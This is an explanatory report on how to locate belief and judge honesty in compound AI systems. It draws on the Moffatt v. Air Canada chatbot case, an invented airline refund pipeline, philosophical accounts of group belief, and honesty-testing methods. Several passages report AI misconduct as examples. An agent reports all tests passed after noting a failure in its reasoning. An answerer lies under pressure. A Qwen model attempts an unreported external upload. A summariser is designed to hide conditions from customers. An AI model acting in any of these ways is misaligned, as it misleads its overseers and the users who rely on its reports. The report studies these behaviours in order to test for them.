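# Belief coherence and honesty in AI systems made of several components

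## Compound AI systems, belief and honesty

A compound AI system uses several interacting parts, such as language models, search components and memories, to do its task. These parts can contradict one another, which makes it unclear what the system believes or whether it is honest. A small-claims case in British Columbia arose from such a contradiction. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that a passenger who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where the policy did not allow requests made after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid $1,630.36 for two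 flights, and applied for the reduction but did not get it.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether from the chatbot or a static page, and saw no reason why a customer should know which of the two to trust. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

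The ruling concerned negligent misrepresentation, which is different from lying. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its representation was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. None of these elements depends on what the speaker believed, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether anyone, or anything, at Air Canada had asserted something it believed to be false. The airline also offered no information about how its chatbot worked. Honesty is harder to judge than liability because it requires comparing a statement with a belief, and a website that carries two contradictory texts has no obvious single belief to use for the comparison.

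### Components and how they connect

Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the term "compound AI system" to a blog post from Berkeley's AI research lab. They write such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of large language models, C is the set of other components (each with its own function and output), and D is the design that connects them. Two systems with the same models and components can therefore differ if their designs send text to different places.

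Where one component ends and the next begins depends on who is looking. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh give the example of a content-moderation service that an outside auditor sees as one component, while someone with internal access sees a model, filters, review queues and layers of customisation. The parts may also have different owners. In their example of a customer-service chatbot, one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, and a client's developer adds safety filters and company knowledge. Each party can usually see only what it manages.

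One role that recurs across systems is the retriever, which finds documents relevant to a question. In the common method that Chen and colleagues describe, software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The retriever turns the question into a vector too, and returns the chunks whose vectors are most similar to it. This method does not check whether a chunk is true.

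The rewriter works before the retriever and turns the user's words into a search query or a fuller question. In Gemini Enterprise, a workplace search product, this step is on by default. In Google Cloud's example, a user describes a faulty "Add to Cart" button at length, mentions an error message, and adds that the code looks correct. The rewriter shortens this to the query "'Add to Cart' button not working on website". It also merges follow-ups, so "laptops for school" and then "not mac" become a single query. Rewriting helps the search, but later components may never receive some of what the user said.

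The answerer is the model that writes the reply the user reads, and the suggester offers further questions to ask. Google's product has both. Google Cloud's *Tool* documents a request format with separate settings for answer generation and related questions, and the answer object in Google Cloud's *Resource* has a field for suggested related questions. Many systems also have a memory, which keeps information between steps or sessions, and helper agents, which are other models that do part of the task.

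Designers can combine these parts in several ways. In a pipeline, the designer fixes the order of the steps, and code passes each step's output to the next. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) identifies two dominant patterns: retrieval-augmented generation, which adds retrieved documents to the model's input, and prompt chaining, in which a definition specifies which prompts feed which later steps. An ensemble puts the same question to several models and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote, sometimes after the models read and revise one another's work.

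An agent scaffold is the software around a model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and helper agents. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it a harness in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*. In a scaffold, the model picks the next step during the run. Stryker, in *What are compound AI systems?*, distinguishes this arrangement, where a model is "in charge", from a pipeline, where programmed logic calls on a model. Real products mix the two. Google's product has fixed query, search and answer phases, but within them a model can plan up to five search steps, choosing each based on the results of the last.

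Disagreements are easier to notice in an ensemble than in a pipeline. Members of an ensemble answer the same question, so any disagreement is visible in their answers. The parts of a pipeline mostly answer different questions, so they can conflict without any two outputs obviously contradicting each other.

### The refund assistant

The refund assistant is an invented example that takes its subject from Moffatt's case but is not a reconstruction of Air Canada's chatbot. It is a pipeline with four components: a rewriter, a retriever, an answerer and a suggester. The airline in the example accepts bereavement fare applications only before travel, and its policy page states this correctly.

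A user asks whether they can fly now and claim later. The rewriter shortens the question and drops the timing. The retriever searches with the shortened question and returns two documents, the policy page and a refund form. The answerer receives the shortened question and both documents, and answers yes. The suggester receives the user's original words and the answer, and suggests a follow-up question.

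| Handoff | Text passed on |
|---|---|
| User to rewriter and suggester | "My grandmother has died. Can I fly now and claim the bereavement fare later?" |
| Rewriter to retriever and answerer | "Can I claim the bereavement fare?" |
| Retriever to answerer | Policy page: "Apply for the bereavement fare before you travel." Refund form: "Use this form to claim a bereavement fare. Attach your ticket and proof of the death." |
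| Answerer to user and suggester | "Yes, you can claim the bereavement fare. Please fill in the refund form." |
| Suggester to user | "Which documents do I need after my trip?" |

It is hard to blame any one component. The rewriter did roughly what Google's does with the shopping-cart question, but here the missing words were essential to the question. The retriever found and delivered the right rule. The answerer gave a defensible reply to the question it received, since a passenger who has not yet flown can claim the fare. But the user asked something else and will read the reply as permission to fly first. The suggester's question then presupposes that a claim after the trip is possible.

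A design that also gave the answerer the user's own words might have caught the error, because the answerer would then have had both the question about timing and the rule about timing.

### Belief

This report uses an operational definition of belief, which leaves open the dispute over whether a language model believes things in the way a person does. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an early draft that has since been superseded, says that a system believes something, or appears to, "if it acts as if it were true". The final paper, *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), turns this into two expectations for a system that answers questions. A system that believes eagles are birds should give the same answer when the question is reworded ("Is an eagle a type of bird?"). It should also answer correctly about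 what follows from that belief, such as that eagles lay eggs, as far as its other knowledge and reasoning allow. Few systems do this perfectly, so belief comes in degrees. *BeliefBank* records each belief as a sentence, a label of true or false, and a strength between 0 and 1, as in ("a poodle is a dog", T, 0.9).

For example, an answerer that believes a passenger can get the bereavement fare after travelling should say no when someone asks "Is it too late to apply once I'm home?", and should see no need to tell a passenger at the gate to apply before boarding. If it accepts the claim in one wording and contradicts it in another, it holds the claim weakly or has no belief on the matter. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that answer is consistent with its replies to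 related questions. When the replies conflict, the benchmark records "no belief".

Repeating a claim is weak evidence of believing it, so *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests whether a model uses a fact when doing a practical task that depends on it, working out what would follow from it, and estimating a quantity that depends on it only through several steps of reasoning. An equivalent test for the refund assistant would be to ask for a bereaved traveller's schedule and check whether the form comes before or after the flight.

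In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single number from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and asked whether it helped an observer predict the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that belief is a useful description of highly capable models. This result concerns individual language models and does not automatically carry over to a pipeline whose parts see different text.

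Even a single model's answers can change with what it has just read. The model in *BeliefBank* answered yes when asked whether swallows have gills, but no when the question came with a reminder that swallows are not fish. In a compound system, earlier components select what to pass to the answering model, so what that model appears to believe depends partly on them.

### Honesty and accuracy, coherence and truth

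Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three properties that ordinary talk runs together. For every statement S:

- a system is honest if it states S only when it believes S;
- it is undeluded if it believes S only when S is true;
- it is truthful if it states S only when S is true.

The first two properties together imply the third, but neither does so alone. Ren and colleagues use "accuracy" for a graded version of the second property, meaning how well a system's beliefs match the facts.

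A model can be honest but wrong. Xiao and colleagues describe one that cites a nonexistent reference, believing it to be real. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classifies such failures as "incompetence" and keeps "dishonesty" for assertions that contradict what the system believes. Xiao and colleagues also imagine an agent that is dishonest despite having an accurate belief. It runs a set of software tests, notes in its reasoning that one has failed, and reports that all of them passed.

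Accuracy and honesty also diverge in measurements. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). Those models are now old, but the result still shows that improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other.

Some accounts of honesty require more than a match between assertion and belief. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) discusses an older example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true and which she believes, but she had a date with him the night before. Under the paper's definition, an act is honest to the extent that it gives the other person real reasons for trust, so Mary's reply fails. This objection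 matters for the suggester, which asserts nothing but still leaves the user with a false impression. The narrower definition is the starting point here because most tests use it.

A set of claims is coherent if they can all be true together. Kassner and colleagues measure coherence against a list of rules such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". Of the rules whose condition the system accepts, they find the share whose conclusion it rejects, and subtract that share from one. A system that accepts the conditions of ten rules and rejects the conclusions of two of them scores 0.8. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. If one component gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and another gives it a 60% chance of being false, the two figures are incoherent because they add up to 130% instead of 100%.

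Coherent claims can still be false. A system that labelled every sentence false would never break a rule of the form "if X is a dog, X has a tail", because it would label "X is a dog" false for every X. If the refund assistant's policy page wrongly allowed late claims, its page, answer and suggested question would agree with each other and all mislead the user. An incoherent set of claims must include at least one false claim, but it can also include true ones, and the incoherence alone doesn't show which claim is false. For example, the assistant's "yes", read as a reply to the user's question, contradicts the policy page, and the page is right.

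To judge whether that "yes" was honest, we have to decide whose belief to compare it with. Xiao and colleagues use the belief of the model responsible for the claim. Here that model is the answerer, which may well have believed that its reply to the shortened question was true. Evans and colleagues give the example of a company whose spokesperson sincerely says something that other staff know to be false. We might say that the company has lied even though the spokesperson has not. The refund assistant had the correct rule in its documents, and even in the answerer's input, when it told the user yes.

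## Which part of a system could hold its beliefs

Whether the refund assistant's "yes" was honest depends on what the assistant believed about late claims, which are applications for the bereavement fare made after the trip. The belief might lie in the final output, the answerer's own judgment, whatever most of the components accept, the stored documents, a record that the airline designates as authoritative, or whatever best explains the system's behaviour. Philosophers have long argued about what it takes for a company or committee to believe something, and their accounts help sort these candidates.

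### The reply and the model that wrote it

The simplest option is to treat the assistant's reply as a statement of its belief. As an answer to the user's question, "yes" means that passengers can claim late, so on this account the assistant believes they can.

Treating a system's outputs as its beliefs would make it honest by definition, because it could never say something it doesn't believe. The account also conflicts with the requirement that a belief hold up across different wordings. Suppose another user asks "What is the deadline for the bereavement fare?" The rewriter has nothing to drop, the retriever finds the same page, and the answerer says that passengers must apply before they travel. If outputs are beliefs, the assistant now believes both that late claims are possible and that they aren't.

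The answerer's own judgment is a better candidate. Nobody asked the answerer about timing, so its reply doesn't show what it would say about late claims. An evaluator would have to ask it directly, in several wordings, with the policy page in its input. If it consistently says that passengers must apply before they travel, then on this account the assistant believes that late claims are impossible. Its reply to the user conflicted with that belief, even though the answerer never received the question that created the conflict.

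But if the evaluator removes the policy page, the answerer must rely on its training alone and may give a different answer, so the verdict depends on which input the evaluator chooses. The account also leaves out the suggester, which produces text for the user too.

### Counting the components

In *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, Gilbert and Pilchman describe a "summative" account of group belief, which they trace to the philosopher Anthony Quinton. In its simple form, a group believes a claim if and only if all or most of its members believe it. A statement about what the group believes is then shorthand for a statement about what its members believe.

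In the refund assistant, the retriever ranks texts by similarity and the rewriter only shortened a question, so neither has a view on late claims. The answerer, as supposed above, rejects late claims, while the suggester's question presupposes that they are accepted. There is no majority, so the assistant has no belief about them. If the airline added three more suggesters of the same kind, four of the seven components would hold that late claims are accepted, so the assistant would believe this even though neither the rule nor the reply had changed.

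List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, calls majority views of this sort "aggregate attitudes". They are an observer's summaries, and they depend on the rule the observer chooses, such as a simple majority or an average. We can ascribe them to people who share only a date of birth. They can also contradict one another even when every member is consistent, as we might expect if no single believer holds them. So a clear majority among the components would not show that the system believed anything.

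Gilbert and Pilchman think the summative account fails even for groups of people. In their example, Joe tells Karen that it's a lovely day, and Karen agrees out of politeness. When Fred grumbles about the weather, Karen replies, "We think it's a lovely day!" Her reply seems right whatever she and Joe privately think. If so, a group can believe something that none of its members believes.

### A position that the members adopt together

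In Gilbert's alternative, the "joint acceptance" model from *Modelling collective belief* (1987), group belief is a kind of agreement. A group believes a claim if and only if its members have each openly and intentionally expressed willingness to accept it jointly with the others, and this is common knowledge among them. In Gilbert and Pilchman's more recent wording, the members are "jointly committed to believe" the claim "as a body", which means they must act together as a single believer would, at least when they speak as members. No member can withdraw alone, and each may rebuke another who denies the claim without a qualification such as "personally".

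Components of a pipeline don't express willingness to one another, and the rewriter can't rebuke the suggester. Read strictly, Gilbert's account therefore gives the refund assistant no beliefs. The airline's managers, however, can jointly accept a policy. Gilbert also allows members to commit in advance to whatever a leader says, and the managers could give a document a similar role. This is the best philosophical support for locating beliefs in a designated record. If the managers designate the policy page, the airline believes that late claims are impossible, but the assistant shares that belief only to the extent that its components work from the page. In the example, only the answerer receives the page that the retriever finds.

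Jennifer Lackey's main objection to joint acceptance is that it confuses believing with lying. Oxford University Press's *Group belief* illustrates this with a lightly fictionalised case. All the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris believe that smoking is addictive and harmful. Because of the money at stake, they jointly accept the opposite as the company's official position, publish it in advertisements and defend it. On Gilbert's account, the company now believes that smoking is safe, so its advertisements are not lies. To sell more tickets, an airline could similarly designate a record that permits late claims, even though every manager knows that the finance department will refuse them.

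Defenders of joint acceptance might say that the company first commits itself to the truth and then separately to spreading the opposite. In *Group belief reconceived* (2022), de Ridder agrees with Lackey that this defence fails, because the directors need never make the first commitment. In the online discussion of Lackey and Bright's *Group Belief* (2020), Bill Wringe suggested instead that joint acceptance counts as belief only if nothing the group does makes more sense on the assumption that it believes the opposite. A tobacco company that seeks out evidence to muddy the issue would fail this test. Lackey replied that the most dangerous liars behave exactly like believers, and that sincere believers have lapses. For example, Lackey believes that scuba diving is safe and lets a daughter take lessons, but is sometimes too afraid to dive. This reply is weaker for software, because an evaluator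 can rerun a pipeline on altered inputs and read every handoff, which nobody can do with a board of directors.

De Ridder's own repair adds the condition that members with decision-making roles must believe that the procedure they use to form the group's view is reliable, meaning likely to produce true results. The tobacco directors know that theirs isn't, so the company doesn't believe that smoking is safe and can lie by saying that it is. The condition allows for honest mistakes, because the members may be wrong about the procedure. De Ridder accepts that it also makes genuine group belief rarer than Gilbert's account implies. Reliability here depends on the quality of the procedure's inputs as well as how it handles them. So if the airline's managers adopted whatever the assistant says as the airline's position, an incorrect "yes" could become the airline's sincere belief, but only while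 the managers didn't know that the rewriter drops important details.

Liam Kofi Bright, who responded to Lackey at the same event, questioned whether an account of group belief should have to separate lies from sincere statements. He imagines a company with a bad procedure for forming its views, whose members come to believe the results sincerely only because the trickster Anansi has interfered. In Bright's view, the bad procedure is what matters for regulation, and the members' new sincerity doesn't improve it. A regulator likewise wouldn't need to decide what the refund assistant believes before faulting it for losing the timing of questions, but finding that fault wouldn't tell us whether the assistant is honest.

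### Members with authority and the reasons they have

Lackey's account, as Pettigrew states it in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, is that a group believes a claim if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and the bases of their beliefs, added together, are not substantively incoherent. Boyd explains in *Would We Lie To You?* that operative members are those with decision-making authority over the domain in question. The bases are the members' reasons and evidence.

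In the refund assistant, the answerer is the obvious operative member for questions about fares. It rejects late claims on the basis of the policy page, which is coherent because it states a single rule. If the answerer is the only operative member, the assistant believes that late claims are impossible but said otherwise. If the suggester is operative too, half of the operative members accept late claims and half reject them. If half counts as "a significant percentage", the assistant would then believe both the rule and its negation.

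This kind of mismatch can arise without anyone noticing. *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) describes a drug company's spokesperson who is asked at a press conference whether the company's slow-release opioid is safe when crushed. The spokesperson is authorised to speak on the subject but hasn't seen the confidential tests, and guesses that it is safe. Most of the board know from those tests that it isn't. On Lackey's account, the company has asserted something it doesn't believe without realising it. The answerer is in a similar position, except that it had the crucial document but not the question.

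Hyska then supposes that an executive kept the spokesperson uninformed on purpose, so that nobody could say the company intended to deceive. If a company lies only when its board intends to deceive, this company did not lie. Someone could build a pipeline the same way, with a rewriter that removes awkward details before they reach the answerer.

The restriction on reasons is harder to defend. Pettigrew imagines a tobacco board of eleven who all believe tobacco causes cancer. Six think it contains chemical A, which is dangerous, and doesn't contain chemical B. The other five think the reverse. If the board then announces that tobacco is harmless, it is surely lying, but on Lackey's account it had no belief to lie about, because its members' reasons contradict one another. The same could happen with two answerers that both reject late claims, one because of the policy page and the other because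 it thinks the airline has abolished the fare. They agree about what to tell the passenger, and it would be odd if their different reasons made it impossible for the system to be dishonest.

Boyd raises a different worry, that groups end up with beliefs that have nothing to do with them. If enough people in charge of the Toronto Maple Leafs, a hockey team, favour the same political candidate, the team has a view on the election, even if its president says that it takes no position. Lackey accepts such consequences. They are more awkward for AI systems, because a language model has opinions on almost everything, and a refund assistant with one operative model would have all of them too.

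### Whether a document can be part of a belief

The policy page is outside every model in the pipeline, so it can hold the assistant's belief only if beliefs can exist outside the thing that does the thinking. Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that they can. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as other people believe it before they recall it.

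Clark and Chalmers point to four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when its information would be relevant. He can get the information from it easily. He automatically endorses what he finds there. And the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past, though they are unsure whether belief requires this.

We can treat the answerer as Otto and the search index as the notebook. The index meets the condition of regular use because the pipeline searches it for every question. (It may not meet this condition if an agent decides whether to search.) Easy access is less certain. Otto can leaf through the whole notebook, but the answerer receives only what the retriever returns for the rewriter's query. The retriever returned the policy page this time, but it might have missed the page with a different query.

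Automatic endorsement is also doubtful. A model can rely on what it learned in training rather than on what it retrieves, and here the answerer's reply is consistent with the page but omits the page's condition. As for past endorsement, airline staff wrote the page, and no component ever had to approve it. The page is therefore at best a borderline part of the assistant's belief, and more plausibly part of the airline's.

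A whole index is a worse candidate for holding a system's beliefs than a single page. Air Canada's website gave Jake Moffatt two contradictory accounts, and if every text in an index counted as a belief, a system built on that site would have believed both.

### Beliefs that explain behaviour

Functional accounts don't look for the belief in any particular place. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit and sets three conditions for an intentional agent:

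- it has states that represent how things are, which are its beliefs;
- it has states that represent how it would like things to be, which are its desires or goals;
- it can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

Firms, states, animals and robots can all meet these conditions. To decide whether something does, List uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether its behaviour is "usefully and voluminously predictable" when we treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals. List argues for taking group agents literally on the grounds that if we can't explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. Economists explain firms' behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to them, whereas ascribing beliefs to the group of pedestrians who happen to be on a street doesn't help explain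 anything.

On such an account, the way a system's parts are connected can matter as much as the parts themselves. Pettigrew gives the example of a university that pays women less and promotes them less often, although few people in it think that women's work is worth less. The university's rules and practices produce this behaviour, and we might say that the university itself holds the belief. Similarly, the refund assistant treats a question about whether someone can claim later as a question about whether they can claim at all. It acts as though timing made no difference, though none of its components need believe that.

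But the assistant gives the right deadline to a user who asks for it. We therefore can't predict its replies to both users by ascribing to it either the belief that late claims are possible or the opposite belief. We can predict both replies if we know that the rewriter shortens questions and sometimes drops the timing. A belief about late claims then adds nothing to the explanation, so by List's own standard we have no reason to ascribe one here. We might have a reason in a system with hundreds of components, where nobody could follow the handoffs and ascribing beliefs was the only practical way to predict what the system would do.

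### The case for no belief at all

A sceptic would go further and deny that any pipeline has beliefs. One argument comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose work Gilbert and Pilchman discuss. For Cohen, believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise, whatever one feels. On this view, organisations have no feelings, so they accept claims without believing them. Gilbert and Pilchman answer that Cohen developed his account by thinking about individual people, and that we shouldn't assume it fits groups.

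For AI systems, much of this dispute is about words. If believing something means acting as if it were true, then belief is already close to what Cohen calls acceptance. A sceptic who insists on the word "acceptance" can still ask whether a system's statements match the premises it works from, which is most of what a test of honesty needs.

In a more technical argument about agency in general, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that anything we call an agent must be identifiable, continuous over time, persistent from one run to the next, and consistent enough to describe without contradiction. Agents built on language models have difficulty meeting each of these conditions because the underlying model keeps no record between calls, can give different outputs for the same prompt, and is very sensitive to small changes in wording. They think memory and tools help but don't remove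 the problem.

The refund assistant clearly fails the consistency condition on late claims, but whether it fails on persistence is less clear. Perrier and Bennett note that corporations, which also lack bodies, get their identity from stable institutional practices such as the law. A pipeline's fixed code and stored documents could play a similar role, and they may change less from run to run than a model's answers.

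Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, replace the general doubt with a criterion for when several agents count as one. They compare two causal models of the same situation, a detailed one in which the agents are separate and a coarser one in which a single agent stands in for them. One mapping, τ, translates outcomes from the detailed model to the coarser one, and another, ω, translates interventions, which are deliberate changes to how parts of the model behave. For every intervention *y* that ω can translate, the models must satisfy

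P(τ(V)) after *y* in the detailed model = P(V\*) after ω(*y*) in the coarser model,

where V and V\* are the variables of the two models. In other words, changing the separate agents and then summarising what happens must give the same probabilities as changing the single agent directly. That single agent must also respond rationally to some goal, for example by always choosing the strategy with the highest expected payoff. Since anything can count as pursuing a goal that is equally satisfied by every outcome, they separately define a "non-trivial" agent, whose behaviour changes in at least some circumstances.

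Jørgensen and colleagues' simplest example is a learning system with two parts. An "actor" chooses actions to get a high score from a "critic", and the critic tries to predict the real reward accurately. Neither part aims at the real reward, but the researchers prove that the two together count as one agent that does.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. After changing the citizens' preferences, they tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. Under median voting, the error was 88.6% lower than that of a baseline that assumed nothing had changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's. The simulation is deliberately simple, but it shows that the usefulness of treating a group as one agent can depend on how the group combines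 its members' choices.

One of their results applies to pipelines. If none of the merged parts changes how it works in response to changes elsewhere, and the coarser model preserves every distinction in the information those parts receive, the merged whole is at most a trivial agent. The refund assistant's components don't adapt to one another once the airline has deployed them, since the rewriter keeps dropping details however the answerer changes. If engineers retrained all the components together to raise customer satisfaction, each would adapt to the others, and the result would no longer rule out a single agent.

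The criterion concerns goals, and a system could pass it without our knowing what it believes. But intervening also suggests a test for belief. Suppose the airline edits its policy page to allow claims for 90 days after the trip. If the page holds the assistant's belief about late claims, the reply to our user should change. It may well stay the same, since "Yes, you can claim the bereavement fare" answers the shortened question under either rule. If it does, the page doesn't function as the assistant's belief for this user.

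### Which accounts survive the example

| Where the belief lies | What the assistant believes about late claims | What the account leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | They are possible, though other replies deny it | How the system could ever be dishonest |
| Answerer's judgment | They are impossible, given the policy page | Which input to use when questioning it |
| Most components (summative) | Nothing | How to count copies and components with no opinion |
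| Designated record (joint acceptance) | They are impossible, but this is the airline's belief | Whether the people who chose the record were sincere |
| Operative members (Lackey) | They are impossible, if only the answerer is operative | Which components have authority, and how many must agree |
| Stored documents (extended mind) | They are impossible, at best as a borderline belief | Which document prevails when two conflict |
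| Best explanation of behaviour (functional) | Nothing | How complex a system must be before beliefs help to explain it |

The final output cannot be what holds the system's beliefs, because the system could then never be dishonest. A simple count of components also fails, because duplicating one can change the result. Each of the other candidates is useful for some purpose, and Pettigrew argues that no single account of group belief is correct for every use. A majority view is good for summarising opinion, and a functional account for explaining behaviour. In law, the right account may depend on the remedy. A fine makes sense if most of a company's board believed what the company denied, since shareholders who lose money will put pressure on the board. An order to change internal rules makes sense if the belief came from the company's procedures.

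The same goes for repairs to the refund assistant. If the answerer got the rule wrong when asked directly, the airline should retrain it. But the answerer gets the rule right, so the airline should change what the rewriter passes on.

The danger of pluralism is that an airline could pick whichever account clears it. Hyska describes companies that do this, blaming a few employees in one case and the whole company in another. The airline could say that its policy page was correct, that its answerer was sincere, or that a pipeline has no beliefs and so can't lie. Anyone making a claim about what a system believes should therefore state which account they are using, and an evaluator should choose the account before seeing which answer it gives.

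## Four standards of honesty for a system with many parts

The refund assistant was not necessarily honest just because every sentence the user read came from a component that believed it. An airline might offer this defense, but the assistant's honesty depends on what the assistant believes. The defense works only if the assistant's belief on a matter is always the belief of whichever component speaks about it.

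The claim can also change between components. The answerer sincerely asserted that a passenger can claim the bereavement fare, but the user took the reply to mean that a passenger can claim it after flying. Sincerity about one of these claims doesn't imply sincerity about the other.

A standard of honesty for a compound system therefore has to specify which beliefs we compare with the system's statement. They could be the beliefs of the model that wrote the statement, or of the organisation on whose behalf it wrote. They could also be the combined knowledge of everyone in the organisation, or anything we can reasonably say that any part of the system believes.

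### Four ways to reach the same wrong answer

A modified refund assistant makes these standards easier to compare. The rewriter now passes on the user's question in full, including the word "later", and a new component, a summariser, condenses the retrieved documents before the answerer sees them. In each of four variants the answerer replies, "Yes, you can claim the bereavement fare after your trip." This is false in every case, but for different reasons:

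- Lost page: the policy page is in the search index, but the retriever doesn't return it.
- Cut condition: the retriever returns the page, but the summariser accidentally drops the words "before you travel".
- Contradicted page: the answerer receives the whole rule, notes in its reasoning that late claims aren't allowed, and says yes anyway.
- Designed omission: the airline's developer has instructed the summariser to leave out conditions, because passengers who read them buy fewer tickets.

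In every variant except the contradicted page, the answerer sees a refund form asking for the passenger's ticket and sincerely concludes that late claims are possible.

### The judgment of the model that speaks

Xiao and colleagues want developers to treat dishonesty as a software defect. They define an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the judgment, at the time, of the model responsible for it, in a task that requires faithful communication. In symbols:

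HB(x, y, j) equals 1 if F(x) = 1 and S(j_p, p) ≠ S(y, p) for at least one proposition p, and 0 otherwise.

Here x is the task and its context, y is the output, and F(x) is 1 if the task requires faithful communication. The term j_p is the model's judgment about p when it makes its final claim about p. S gives a stance on p, with 1 for affirming p and 0 for denying it.

In the earlier example of the agent that hides a failed test, p is "all the tests passed". The agent denies p in its reasoning, so S(j_p, p) = 0, but affirms p in its report, so S(y, p) = 1. The stances differ and the agent was supposed to report faithfully, so this is an honesty bug. If we had the same report and test log but no evidence of the agent's reasoning, we would know that the report was false, but not whether it was dishonest.

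The definition deliberately excludes several cases. An agent playing a werewolf in the party game Werewolf may claim to be a villager, because the game permits deception, which makes F(x) 0. A model may change its mind while reasoning, because only its final judgment counts. The formula applies only where both stances are clear, so it doesn't cover omissions, implied claims or differences in confidence.

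For a compound system, the most important consequence is that information lost between components can lead the model to make a false report honestly. Suppose a scaffold shortens the test log before the model writes its report and drops the line about a failed test. If the model then concludes that everything passed and says so, it has made an honest mistake. If it still judges that a test failed, the same report is an honesty bug. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose testing complete agents as well as models on their own. A tester would keep the model and its settings fixed, change how the scaffold stores or summarises a failed result, and examine the model's judgment and its claim together.

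Finding out what the model judged is difficult. The most direct evidence is the original text of its reasoning, but this can be incomplete or misleading. Xiao and colleagues cite a report by Cohere, an AI company, in which a Qwen model attempted an external upload even though its reasoning described replying without using any tools. Testers can also ask the model follow-up questions, but its answers may reflect a judgment it formed later. If the evidence is insufficient, the verdict is "inconclusive", not a pass. If missing evidence counted as a pass, an airline could improve its results by no longer recording its answerer's reasoning.

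The MASK benchmark by Ren and colleagues compares a model's answers with and without pressure to deceive. To test the answerer this way, we could give it the policy page and ask in several neutral wordings whether passengers can apply after their trip. We would then ask again with an instruction from the airline never to discourage a booking. If the answerer answers no to the neutral versions and yes under pressure, it is lying. If it answers yes throughout, it is wrong but honest. If its neutral answers conflict, it has no belief to compare with its answer under pressure.

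This method needs care in a pipeline, because the tester decides what the model sees. In the cut-condition variant, the answerer never received the words "before you travel". A tester who supplied the full page would get a "no" and might wrongly conclude that the answerer had lied to the user. The tester has to ask the neutral questions with exactly the input the answerer had when it replied. The benchmark's scores also describe single models, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an answerer receives accurate summaries.

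By the speaker standard, only the contradicted page involves an honesty bug. In the designed omission, the answerer believes what it says, and the summariser only leaves something out. The airline could therefore pass every test of this kind by keeping its answerer ignorant. The narrow standard is useful to an engineer, who can tell from a detected bug which model needs attention, but the passenger is misled either way.

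### What the airline says and believes

We can instead treat the airline as the speaker and the assistant as its spokesperson. *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio, 2022) quotes Jennifer Lackey's definition, under which a group lies to someone if and only if it states a claim to them, believes the claim is false, and intends to be deceptive about the claim in stating it.

A spokesperson in Lackey's sense doesn't need a script. Someone with authority to speak on a subject can answer questions without consulting the group, and the group has then asserted the answer, even if every member protests. An airline that puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about fares plausibly gives it this kind of authority. (The tribunal in Moffatt's case held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's words, though it was deciding liability and not what counts as an assertion.)

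Lackey also requires the spokesperson to intend to convey the information, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. The philosopher Neri Marsili objects to this condition because people often intend to convey things they only hint at. For Marsili, asserting something means stating it explicitly, presenting it as true and taking responsibility for its truth. A speaker who takes responsibility must give reasons if challenged and can be sanctioned if the claim is false. For the assistant, the airline bears this responsibility, since nobody can fine an answerer. On this account, the suggester's question "Which documents do I need after my trip?" would be misleading but not a lie, because it states nothing.

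Marsili would also relax the other two conditions. A robber caught on camera may deny the robbery for a legal advantage, without hoping to convince anyone, and we would still call the denial a lie. A group can also lie while it has doubts. Marsili counts a statement as insincere if the group is more confident that it is false than that it is true. If the airline's managers think there is an 80% chance that the finance department will refuse late claims, but have the assistant promise that they will be accepted, the managers are lying. If the managers never tried to find out, they have no such confidence either way, and the promise is what philosophers call "bullshit", meaning speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

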